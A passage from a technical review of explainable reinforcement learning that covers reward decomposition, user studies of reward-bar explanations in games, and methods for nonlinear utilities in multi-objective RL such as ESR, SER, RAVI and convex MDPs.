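*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and places reward decomposition among the methods that explain a single action, rather than a sequence of actions or a whole policy. A 2022 survey with the same main title concludes that explanations based on rewards need further steps before people can act on them. One reason is that a component value doesn't identify the events behind it. A collision value of −0.5 could mean a 50% chance of a bump with a 1-point penalty or a 0.5% chance of a crash with a 100-point penalty.

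Splitting the value by time provides some of the missing detail. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the treasure route is worth 3.26 and the coin route 3.52. Separate components for coins and treasure would show what the drone expects to collect, but not when. Predictions for each step show that the drone would start collecting coins early but reach the treasure only at the end, and that this delay is the only reason to prefer the coins.

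Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to predict each of the next 40 rewards separately, plus the total of all later ones. With different numbers of predictions, the agents scored about as well as the originals, and training ran about 10% slower. In one Seaquest scene, they compared the agent's predictions for firing and for doing nothing. The agent predicted a reward slightly sooner if it fired, but the same rewards after that either way, so it would probably have fired a moment later anyway.

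They left the combination with reward components to future work. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) provides it by predicting each component at each future step. The method can also predict the probability of a chosen event at each step, which would distinguish the likely bump from the rare crash. However, it covers only a limited number of steps, and later rewards can matter. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, the explanation could leave out up to 37% of the largest possible value.

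These event predictions run alongside the agent's own values and don't determine its choices, so they aren't sound explanations in Lin, Lam and Fern's sense. Their agent, by contrast, has to choose actions through its predictions. It predicts quantities that people have picked, such as how much the lander will use its main engine or whether it will land safely, and a second network combines them into a value for each action. They extend minimal sufficient explanations to this agent by dividing the difference in value between two actions among the predictions, even when the combination is nonlinear. But the agent has to learn how to combine the predictions, whereas with reward components and a known weighted sum the designer can supply the combination.

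## Do component explanations help people understand an agent?

The engineers in these case studies were inspecting agents they had built themselves, so the studies don't show whether other people can understand an agent from its component values. Researchers often don't test whether their explanations help people understand an agent. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières counts 238 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, only 55 of which include a user study of their method.

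Understanding an agent can mean predicting its next action, identifying what it values, or finding a fault in it. A person may be able to do one of these without the others. Someone who knows that the delivery robot values deliveries more than fuel may still not know whether it will take the road, because that depends on how much fuel the road uses. Someone who has watched it take the road every day can predict its choice without knowing why. Both might miss that the robot overestimates the risk of a collision.

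### An experiment with a strategy game

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 124 people at Oregon State University. None were majoring in computer science or had taken a course in AI, but 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) is a shorter account of the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

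The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four objects, such as forts and cities, and had to attack one of them on each turn. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points for harm to its friends or itself. It had learned six component values with Sarsa, including one for damaging enemy forts and one for destroying friendly forts.

The researchers compared four conditions, with about 30 people in each:

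- no explanation;
- saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's values;
- reward bars, which show the six component values for each of the four actions;
- both maps and bars.

On each of 14 turns, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before they saw its choice and any explanation. The predictions therefore tested whether people could apply earlier explanations to a new situation.

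At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They also added a few points for subtler observations and deducted a few for mistakes. The table shows the differences in these scores, with effect sizes calculated from the published test statistics.

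| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and bars, against no explanation | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars, against everyone who did not | 0.46 | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw maps, against everyone who did not | 0.31 | 0.086 |

The difference in the first row is about 23 points, or nearly one of the four ideas. Bars without maps did not produce significantly better descriptions than no explanation, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

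People seemed to learn different things from the bars and the maps. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its total score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen saliency maps. But some of the benefit of the bars may have come from their label. The researchers introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score, and writing that the agent maximises its score was worth 25 points.

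### Predicting the next action

The bars did not reliably help people predict what the agent would do. Each group, including the one without explanations, predicted best on several of the 14 turns, and nobody's predictions improved steadily over the session. On four turns, at least three-quarters of the people without an explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement.

Reward bars helped most when the map contained an enemy tank. Many people expected the agent to attack the tank to protect a friendly city, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. None of its six reward components referred to tanks. On all three turns with a tank, the two groups that saw reward bars predicted the agent's actions most accurately, although most people in every group were wrong on two of those turns.

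On another turn, everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted the agent's action incorrectly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. Many people who saw bars tried to predict the agent's next action by guessing what its next bars would look like. Those who saw only bars also referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group, perhaps because they concentrated on the bars at the expense of the game map.

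Reading the bars also took effort. Each turn had 24 bars, one for each of six components under each of four actions. On a standard questionnaire, people who saw bars rated mental demand 0.54 standard deviations higher than people who saw only saliency maps. Showing both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time on 17 turns, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. On three turns, they made the least accurate predictions of any group, while people with no explanation made the most accurate.

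These comparisons are partly confounded. People given both explanations saw four rows of saliency maps, while people given only maps saw one, so some of the extra load may have come from the additional maps.

### Identifying what the agent values

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities. After excluding online participants who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, they had 127 people in a study of simulated highway driving and 159 in a study of Ms. Pac-Man.

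The driving study used four agents with different weights on changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. The Ms. Pac-Man study used three agents with different weights on pellets, power pellets, blue ghosts and dying. For each pair of rewards in a question, participants said whether the agent preferred one of them or was indifferent, and if it had a preference, which one.

Every participant saw each agent in a few selected situations. For some participants, the researchers chose these at random from the agent's recorded behaviour. For others, they used a method called HIGHLIGHTS to choose situations in which the agent's action mattered most according to its own value estimates. Within each group, some people saw short videos and others saw still images with reward bars.

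In both studies, people who saw reward bars correctly identified significantly more preferences than people who saw videos (p below 0.02 for driving and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man), even though the reward bars came with still images, which showed less of the agent's behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS improved on randomly chosen videos in Ms. Pac-Man but not in driving. Adding it to reward bars made no significant overall difference in either study.

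It did seem to help when an agent's preference was weak. The next table shows how often people correctly identified two such preferences.

| Preference | Random videos | HIGHLIGHTS videos | Random images with bars | HIGHLIGHTS images with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up over changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Blue ghosts over pellets | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

There were three possible answers, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Even with the best explanation, almost half the participants misjudged the driving agent's preference, and no group did better than chance on the question about the ghosts.

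The test also favoured reward bars, because participants had to rank the reward components and the bars showed a value for each one. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers could not infer an agent's priorities from the size of each reward, since pellets are worth little but there are many of them. They instead based the answer key on each agent's actions and component values over several games, so participants who saw the bars had some of the same information.

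The tallest bar also may not explain the agent's choice, because a component can have the same large value for every action. People can spot this only by comparing the bars for different actions. Participants in the driving study could do so, but those in the Ms. Pac-Man study saw only the bars for the chosen action. Their answers show that they could read which rewards the agent expected, but not necessarily that they understood why it acted.

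*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the explanation did not name the rewards. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating power pellets and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They recruited 100 people online, who tried to identify an agent's goal from each of four types of explanation. One type described the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, split by time rather than by component.

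With this explanation, people chose the correct goal 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the sign alone. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing. With a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, people chose correctly 53.0% of the time. The experiment did not test component values, but it suggests that much of what people learn from a component explanation comes from names such as "speeding up" and "blue ghosts".

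Some explanations add other information to the component values. Iucci and colleagues combined them with a description of a robot's policy in a task the robot shared with a person. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), by Amitai, Septon and Amir, shows them together with what would have happened after a different action. To learn whether the component values contribute anything, researchers need to test each part alone as well as both together, as the strategy-game and driving experiments did.

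### Whether people know when they have understood

Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. In the driving study, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in every condition, although people who saw reward bars gave more correct answers. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the average rating was about 5.4 out of 7 whether people saw reward bars, HIGHLIGHTS videos or both, compared with 4.9 for random videos. However, people answered more questions correctly with reward bars than with HIGHLIGHTS videos.

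Similarly, Towers and colleagues found that participants were often highly overconfident, and that their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. More confident participants were more accurate with the training videos but less accurate with a plain description of the agent's next action. Confidence had no clear relationship with accuracy for the predicted rewards. Developers who test explanations only by asking users whether they are helpful could therefore choose a less effective one.

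Anderson and colleagues left out confidence ratings because of limited time. Their questionnaire measured effort, so it can't show whether people who saw reward bars knew when their predictions were likely to be wrong.

### When the bars are misleading

None of these experiments deliberately showed people wrong component values to test whether they would believe them, though two came close by accident.

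In the strategy game, the component values for harming friends were often strongly negative even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. This happened because Sarsa includes exploratory moves in the values it learns. Even at the end of training, the agent took a random action on one turn in ten, and some of these actions hit friendly units. Once trained, the agent no longer explored and appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no alternative, so its reward bars showed penalties for damage it would almost never do.

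Anderson and colleagues call this error "paranoia". Only eight people described it, all of them among the roughly 62 who had seen reward bars. This is some evidence that component values can expose a fault that people would otherwise miss. But most people who saw the bars did not mention the error. They may have believed the bars, overlooked the problem or thought it unimportant, and we can't tell which without confidence ratings.

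Septon and colleagues trained their agents with local bootstrapping. The bars still showed the values behind each choice, but they could greatly overestimate what the agent would collect, as in Cliffworld. Participants only ranked the agent's priorities, so the study could not show whether the bars misled them about how it would behave.

Researchers could test for false confidence by moving value from one reward component to another without changing the total. An agent that takes the road to make deliveries could then appear to take it to save fuel. If people confidently accepted this altered explanation, that would show that reward bars can mislead people as well as inform them. The experiment could also test whether watching the agent's behaviour helps people notice the error.

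### From small games to debugging

The positive results come from games with three to six reward components and at most nine actions. Lunar Lander, with nine components and four actions, would need 36 bars for each decision. Minimal sufficient explanations should reduce the number of bars, but both experiments with reward bars showed every component. A shorter explanation might help people more, or it might hide the component they needed. The experiments also do not show whether people can use the influence measure for continuous actions.

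Another weakness of the strategy-game experiment is that Anderson and colleagues assigned conditions to whole laboratory sessions of up to six people but analysed participants as independent individuals. If something about a session affected everyone in it, the p-values make the results look more certain than they are.

The evidence suggests that labelled component values can help people without AI training in a fairly narrow way, by helping them describe how an agent decides and rank what it values. The evidence that component values help find and repair faults comes mainly from developers. Juozapaitis and colleagues found positive values for penalties, and MacGlashan and colleagues found a missing input and a penalty for falling that discouraged walking. These faults were real, but the developers had no comparison group and might have found them from recorded rewards or videos.

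A fairer test would give engineers unfamiliar agents with known faults, such as a missing input or a badly chosen weight. Some engineers would see component values and others only the composite value, but all would have the same recordings and reward logs. The researchers could then compare how many faults each group found, how long each group took, and how often each tried to fix something that was not broken.

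## When the known utility is nonlinear

When the utility is nonlinear, a single reward number per step can leave out information the agent needs to find the best policy. The summed reward is enough if the utility is linear.

Suppose a delivery robot makes two deliveries a day, each to either the north village or the south village. A delivery to the north earns the reward vector (1,0) and a delivery to the south earns (0,1). The designer wants both villages to receive deliveries, so the known utility is the smaller of the two totals. Each day is one episode, and there is no discounting.

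### Three ways to apply the same utility

The designer can apply this utility at three different points:

- Per-step scalarisation applies it to each step's reward vector and adds up the results.
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies it to each episode's total and then averages over episodes.
- Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages the totals over episodes and then applies it once.

| Policy | Possible totals for a day | Average total | Per-step | ESR | SER |
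|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | (2,0) | (2,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One delivery to each village | (1,1) | (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin before each delivery | (2,0) 25%, (1,1) 50%, (0,2) 25% | (1,1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Toss one coin in the morning, then make both deliveries to the same village | (2,0) 50%, (0,2) 50% | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot can't learn from per-step scalarisation, because every delivery leaves one village with nothing on that step. Per-step scalarisation works well when a single step has a meaningful utility, as with the force of a car collision.

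Replacing the utility with a weighted sum doesn't help either. With equal weights, every policy in the table is equally good, and with unequal weights the robot always serves the same village. In an example from Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, a taxi can earn totals of (3,0), (1,1) or (0,2) in two neighbourhoods. No weights make the balanced option even tie for best. If the weights add up to 1, the first weight would have to be at most 1/3 for (1,1) to score as well as (3,0), and at least 1/2 for it to score as well as (0,2).

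The choice between ESR and SER depends on whether people care about each outcome or only the average. If the villagers can store supplies, the long-run average may be enough, but if they need fresh food every day, each day's total matters. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a power plant. If regulators limit its emissions over a year, it can make up for a dirty day with a clean one, so SER is appropriate. If they fine it for each day above a limit, ESR is appropriate. Even with a formula in hand, the designer doesn't fully know the utility until they decide whether to apply it to each outcome or to the average.

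For a *concave* utility, such as the smaller total, the utility of an average is never lower than the average of the utilities. ESR therefore can't exceed SER. A convex utility reverses this and favours risk. Hayes and colleagues compare two lotteries using the utility x² + y²:

| | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | (4,3) or (2,3), 50% each | (1,3) 90%, (10,2) 10% |
| Average reward | (3,3) | (1.9,2.9) |
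| SER | 18 | 12.02 |
| ESR | 19 | 19.4 |

SER favours the first lottery, while ESR favours the second because of its small chance of a very large reward.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

The Bellman equation lets an agent choose its next action by looking only at future rewards. This works for a weighted sum because rewards already received add the same amount to every option. With a nonlinear utility, rewards already received can change which option is best.

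Suppose the robot has already made a delivery to the north. Looking only at the future, another delivery north would earn (1,0) and a delivery south would earn (0,1), and each has a utility of 0. But the totals for the day would be (2,0) and (1,1), with utilities of 0 and 1. If c is the accumulated reward vector and F is the future reward vector, then in general

max E[ u(c + F) ] ≠ u(c) + max E[ u(F) ].

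Here, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Hayes and colleagues use this inequality to explain why many traditional multi-objective methods don't work for ESR.

Ignoring past rewards can also make an agent choose the worse option. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the utility is the product of two reward totals, and the agent can earn either (1,1) or (10,0) from now on. The first option looks better, with a product of 1 instead of 0. But if the agent has already accumulated (0,10), the final totals are (1,11) and (10,10), so the second option is better, with a product of 100 instead of 11.

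If the robot knows which delivery it is making, it can plan to go north first and south second without remembering its rewards. This plan fails if a road closure randomly determines where the first delivery goes. A robot that knows only which delivery it is making then has an ESR of 0.5 whatever it does next, while one that remembers where the first delivery went can choose the other village and reach an ESR of 1.

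Randomness can partly make up for missing memory. In the original example, a robot that can't tell the first delivery from the second gets an ESR of 0 if it always makes the same choice, but 0.5 if it tosses a coin each time.

### Adding accumulated rewards to the state

For ESR, restoring the missing information turns the task back into an ordinary decision problem. The designer adds the accumulated rewards c to the state and gives the agent the increase in utility as its reward:

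r = u(c_new) − u(c_old).

These increases add up to the final utility minus the starting utility, and the starting utility is 0 in the delivery example. After a delivery north, c is (1,0). Going north again leaves the smaller total at 0 and gives no reward, while going south raises it to 1 and gives a reward of 1. Ordinary Q-learning can therefore learn to serve both villages. In a finite problem with a fixed number of steps, the larger state removes the need for randomness, as long as it includes the number of steps left.

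With discounting, the agent needs to know the current time as well as c, because the time determines how much the next reward will count. If γ is 0.9, a delivery south adds 0.9 to the total on the second step but 0.81 on the third.

A single scalar reward is therefore enough to learn from, but the agent also has to observe the components, or work them out from its past states and actions, to keep track of c. If it received only the increases in utility, it would see 0 after the first delivery wherever it went. It still needs the components after training.

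The agent doesn't need a separate value for each component, and average component values aren't enough to calculate ESR. The last three policies in the delivery table all have component values of 1 for the north and 1 for the south at the start of the day, but their ESRs are 1, 0.5 and 0. A nonlinear utility is a good reason to observe the components, but for ESR it isn't a reason to learn the value functions described in the earlier sections.

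### The cost of the larger state

Adding the accumulated rewards to the state can make the state space much larger. If a task has 100 steps and each component can reach any whole number from 0 to 100, two components have 101² = 10,201 possible combinations for each original state, and five have about 10.5 billion.

A designer who knows the utility can sometimes store less. When the utility is the smaller of two totals, the best action depends only on the difference between them, because adding the same amount to both raises every option's utility equally. The 10,201 combinations reduce to 201 differences. If deliveries to a village beyond the 20th added no value, the designer could also stop counting at 20.

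Peng and colleagues developed a general method called Reward-Aware Value Iteration, or RAVI. It works backwards from the end of the episode, where the value is u(c). With t steps left in an episode of T steps, the value is

V(s,c,t) = max E[ V(s', c + γ^(T−t) R(s,a), t − 1) ],

where the maximum is over actions a and R(s,a) is the reward vector. To keep the number of accumulated totals finite, RAVI rounds each one down to a multiple of a chosen number α. Its running time grows in proportion to

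S² A (T/α)^d,

for S states, A actions and d components. With d fixed, this is polynomial in the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of components.

Peng and colleagues prove that RAVI comes as close to the best ESR as desired if the utility is continuous in a suitably uniform sense and α is small enough. This guarantee can require a lot of computation. For example, when the utility is the smaller of two reward totals over 100 steps, guaranteeing an ESR within 1 of the best requires an α of 1/200, which allows up to 20,000² = 400 million combinations of accumulated rewards per state. RAVI can update many combinations at once, so a graphics processor speeds it up. In their experiments, a graphics processor was about 560 times faster than a 16-core processor.

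They used a much coarser α of 1 in two simulated tasks. In the first, a taxi had 100 steps to carry passengers from several queues while balancing the trips between queues. In the second, an agent collected resources while avoiding enemies, and its utility subtracted the cube of any damage above a threshold of 2. The table compares ESR estimates for RAVI and three other methods. "Rotation" follows each component's best policy in turn, for an equal number of steps, and WelfareQ is a version of Q-learning that considers past rewards when choosing actions.

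| Task and utility | RAVI | Rotation | WelfareQ | Equal weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 2 queues, geometric mean | 7.56 | 6.41 | 5.34 | 0 |
| Taxi, 5 queues, geometric mean | 2.31 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Taxi, 2 queues, smallest total | 3.00 | 4.07 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Taxi, 5 queues, smallest total | 1.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource collection, damage threshold | 3.40 | 0.85 | 1.44 | 1.20 |

RAVI had the highest average in 19 of the 22 comparisons across utilities and numbers of queues. In one exception, rotation did clearly better with two queues when the utility was the smallest total, as in the delivery example. The theoretical guarantee didn't apply because of the coarse rounding. Rotation also suits the two-queue task, since spending half the time on each queue is a sensible way to balance them, but it failed completely with five queues.

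RAVI needs a model of the environment. Peng and colleagues also describe a version that learns the model by exploring, and prove that the experience and computation it needs are polynomial in the number of states but still exponential in the number of components. They tested only the planning method.

### Learning from complete returns

Neural networks can take the accumulated rewards as inputs and generalise between similar totals, so they don't need a separate entry for each combination. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, use this approach in Expected Utility Policy Gradient, or EUPG. The policy receives the state, the accumulated rewards and the time. At the end of an episode, the method minimises

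− Σ_t u(c_t + F_t) log π(a_t | s_t, c_t, t),

where F_t is the reward vector collected from step t onwards. Past and future rewards are added before the utility is applied. If the robot goes north and then south, the utility is 1 and both actions become more likely in the situations where it took them. If it goes north twice, the utility is 0 and neither action gets any reinforcement. The policy can therefore learn to go south after a delivery north and north after a delivery south.

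EUPG credits every action in an episode with the same final utility, so its updates can be noisy. A planner can instead compare several continuations from the robot's current position. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) presents two methods that do this for a known utility.

The first, NLU-MCTS, builds a tree of possible actions and outcomes. From a new point in the tree, it simulates random actions until the episode ends. It adds the simulated rewards to those already received, applies the utility to the total and uses the result to update the estimates along the path. While planning, it selects the branch with the highest value of

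v_i + C √( ln N / n_i ),

where v_i is the branch's average utility, n_i is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the point above it, and C controls exploration. After a delivery north, simulations of the south branch give a utility of 1 and simulations of the north branch give 0.

The second method, DMCTS, keeps several slightly different estimates of each branch's expected utility. After every simulation, each estimate has a 50% chance of being updated with the new result. The method then chooses a branch by picking one estimate at random for each and following the branch with the highest estimate. Branches with few simulations have more varied estimates, so the method is more likely to explore them.

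Hayes and colleagues report that both methods achieved higher expected utility than earlier multi-objective methods. They used EUPG as their benchmark for ESR. Unlike EUPG, tree search has the advantage of using a simulator to test many continuations before each decision.

An actor-critic method needs a critic that accounts for the variation between episodes. If the robot tosses a coin before each delivery, a critic that predicts only the average total gives (1,1), which has a utility of 1, although the ESR is 0.5. Reymond and colleagues' Multi-Objective Categorical Actor-Critic (MOCAC) instead predicts the joint probability distribution of the component returns. For the robot, it would predict a 25% chance of (2,0), a 50% chance of (1,1) and a 25% chance of (0,2). Averaging the utilities of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, gives the correct 0.5. To plan maintenance under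 a known nonlinear utility, *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) combines this critic with an actor designed for very large sets of actions.

A joint distribution takes a lot of memory to store as a table of probabilities. With 11 possible returns per component, two components need 121 probabilities, while five need 161,051. Peng, Pauwels and Baier, in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, also criticise EUPG and MOCAC for noisy, inefficient learning and for having many settings to tune. They propose a critic for the utility itself. This fits the larger-state argument that, once the state includes the accumulated rewards, the agent can learn the expected utility directly as a single number.

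Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, propose a value-based method that also uses return distributions to learn a policy for ESR. Their theory covers utilities whose slope is limited, so that a small error in the predicted distribution can cause only a small error in expected utility. A utility with a sudden jump, such as a fixed fine for exceeding a limit, doesn't meet this condition.

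### Changing the reward for SER

Under SER, a good choice on one day can depend on what the robot does on other days. This makes randomness useful even with perfect memory. Suppose the robot makes only one delivery a day. Always going to the same village gives an SER of 0. If it goes north with probability p, its average total is (p, 1 − p), so its SER is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The SER is highest, at 0.5, when the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin.

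No fixed scalar reward makes the fair coin the only best policy. If a delivery north earns w_N and a delivery south earns w_S, the average reward is

p w_N + (1 − p) w_S.

If the rewards differ, the robot should always choose the village with the higher reward. If they are the same, every p is equally good, including those with an SER of 0. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result with the same reasoning. Every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but some objectives have no deterministic optimal policy.

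Zahavy and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The average of each reward component is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so maximising a concave utility of the averages is the same as minimising a convex function of the frequencies, the negative of the utility. A problem of this form is a *convex MDP*. Other examples are learning to imitate an expert and exploring as many states as possible.

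They show that a sequence of ordinary reinforcement-learning problems can solve a convex MDP. For a known utility of several components, a simple version works as follows:

1. Average the component returns of all the policies found so far.
2. Calculate how much the utility would rise with a small increase in each average.
3. Use these rates as weights to combine the components into one scalar reward.
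4. Find the best policy for that reward and add it to the collection.

In the two-delivery example, suppose the first policy always goes north, so the average total is (2,0). Only more deliveries to the south would raise the smaller total, so the weights are (0,1), and the next reward is 0 for a delivery north and 1 for a delivery south. The best policy for this reward always goes south and has an average total of (0,2). Averaging the two policies gives (1,1), which has an SER of 1, the highest possible.

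At (1,1), the rates aren't uniquely defined because neither total is smaller. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the north, it adds another "always north" policy, and the average becomes (1.33, 0.67). The next policy goes south and restores the balance. After K policies, the SER is at least 1 − 1/K. In general, with suitable methods for choosing the rewards and policies, Zahavy and colleagues guarantee that the gap from the best value shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Halving the gap can therefore take four times as many rounds, and each round may require solving a full reinforcement-learning problem.

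Each of the two policies has an SER of 0 on its own, so the robot has to mix them. It could choose one at random each morning, which is the last policy in the delivery table and has an SER of 1 and an ESR of 0. It could instead toss a coin before each delivery, matching the average frequency of each action, which gives the same SER but an ESR of 0.5. A perfect solution for SER can therefore be the worst possible one for ESR.

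The guarantee requires a concave utility. For other utilities, Zahavy and colleagues show that the method can still give upper and lower bounds on the best value, but the bounds may be far apart. Some utilities have no best policy. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, examines in general which utilities have one. Suppose the robot makes one delivery a day and only deliveries to the north count, but the utility drops to 0 if the south never gets anything. Under SER, going north 99% of the time is better than 98%, and 99.9% is better still, but going north 100% of the time gives a utility of 0. A continuous utility avoids this problem in a finite MDP.

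### Concave utilities of long-run averages

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization* (Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan, 2022) studies tasks that continue indefinitely and have a concave utility of the average reward per step. If the transition probabilities are known, an optimisation program can find the best action frequencies directly. When the utility is the smaller of the two averages, this program is linear. In the delivery example, it maximises z subject to z ≤ p and z ≤ 1 − p, which gives p = 0.5.

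When the transition probabilities are unknown, their algorithm counts the transitions it observes, samples a plausible model and follows the best policy for that model. It samples a new model each time the number of visits to some state and action has doubled. After T steps, the expected gap between the best utility and the utility of the rewards actually received is at most on the order of

L D K S √( A log T / T ).

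Here K is the number of components, L measures how steeply the utility can change, and D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Unlike RAVI's running time, this bound grows only linearly with K, because the agent doesn't need to track every combination of accumulated rewards.

The difference between ESR and SER can become small in a long task if the policy keeps randomizing its actions, because one run can then be nearly as balanced as the average of many. If the robot tosses a coin before each of 1,000 deliveries, the village with fewer deliveries receives about 487 on average, close to the ideal 500. With only two deliveries, the same policy averages half the ideal. The difference also remains in a long task if the robot tosses one coin at the start and serves the same village for the whole run.

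Agarwal and colleagues also propose methods for neural networks. If J_k is the expected return of component k, the gradient of the utility is

∇u = Σ_k (∂u/∂J_k) ∇J_k.

The first factor is the current weight of component k, and the second shows how to change the policy to earn more of that component. If the robot goes north with probability 0.6 before each delivery, its average total is (1.2, 0.8). The weights are then 0 for north and 1 for south, so the update makes deliveries to the south more likely.

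One version estimates returns from complete episodes. The other adds a critic with one head per component and uses the weighted sum of the heads' predictions to reduce noise in the updates. Separate heads are useful here because the weights change during training, as they did when MacGlashan and colleagues gradually raised the penalty for falling.

The researchers tested the methods over ten runs on three tasks with concave utilities: sharing a wireless channel between four users, finding treasure quickly in a grid and serving four queues fairly. The baselines applied the utility at each step. On the wireless task, the model-based method did best, and Q-learning did worst because its policies were deterministic. On the queues, both neural-network methods beat their standard versions, and the one with critics learned faster. But on the treasure task, where a deterministic policy was best,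 the new policy-gradient method was only slightly better than the standard one.

These results mostly show the benefit of optimising the right objective, since the standard methods maximised a different one. They don't show that separate critics are better than a single critic trained on the same changing weighted reward.

### Effects on several timescales

The best point to apply a utility isn't always clear, because the same task can have immediate, monthly and long-term consequences. In their August 2026 paper, Mertens and colleagues argue that using only one of the three criteria can then miss important effects. They give the example of a company that assigns three employees to three tasks involving toxic substances. A high dose can cause harm within a day, but smaller doses can also add up over a month or years.

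Each employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by 1 minus the employee's skill, plus random noise. The daily utility falls sharply around a dose of 25, and the monthly utility falls around a total of 400. Without noise, the starting assignment gives daily doses of 17.5, 10 and 8, all below 25, but the first employee's total over 30 days is 525, well above 400.

Mertens and colleagues trained a different algorithm for each criterion, using three random seeds:

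| Criterion | Algorithm | Learned schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step | Deep Q-learning | Mostly keeps employees on the tasks that match their skills |
| ESR | EUPG | Rotates employees, with monthly totals around 400, but sometimes exceeds daily limits |
| SER | A version of PPO | Rotates the two most skilled and gives the third much higher doses |
| All three combined | Evolutionary search | Gives the third employee the most toxic task even more often |

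The last method multiplies the daily, monthly and long-term utilities. The researchers conclude that the company needs more employees or better protection, which it might have missed by looking only at ESR or per-step utility.

The delivery example confirms that the three criteria can favour different policies, but the toxicity experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Under the published formulas, the balanced schedule learned for ESR isn't optimal for ESR. If all three employees receive about 400 in a month, each contributes about 0.5, for a total utility of 1.5. If instead the first employee always gets the second most toxic task, the second the safest and the third the most toxic, their monthly doses before noise are 187.5, 120 and 1,680, and the total utility is about 1.98. Harming one person scores higher because the utility curve flattens out at high doses, so going further over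 the limit barely lowers that person's utility. The monthly noise is too small to reverse this. Some of the differences in the table must therefore come from the algorithms, and the SER schedule is as much a result of a badly chosen utility as of the point at which that utility was applied.

The broader argument doesn't depend on this experiment. In radiotherapy, for example, doctors must limit the damage from each session while delivering a large enough total dose to kill the tumour. Mertens and colleagues expect methods for such problems to need distributions of both rewards and returns, and note that finding a good policy would still be difficult with them.

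### Nonlinear utilities with a single reward

An agent may need to track its accumulated reward even if there is only one reward component. Before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Hayes and colleagues, many investment bankers received a guaranteed salary plus a bonus that depended on their returns. A banker who had lost money could earn a bonus only by taking bigger risks to win it back. The best next investment therefore depended on past results, even though money was the only reward.

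Vamplew and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning should generally treat rewards and utility separately, even for single-reward problems. The reward would record what happened, and the utility would measure how much people valued it. In one of their examples, a mining company earns money for each unit of ore but pays a penalty if its total output is too low to fulfil its contracts. Because the penalty depends on the total, it isn't a fixed reward for each unit.

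Another example is an agent that should stop once it has enough. If a robot needs to collect three parcels, its utility could be

u = −|3 − total|.

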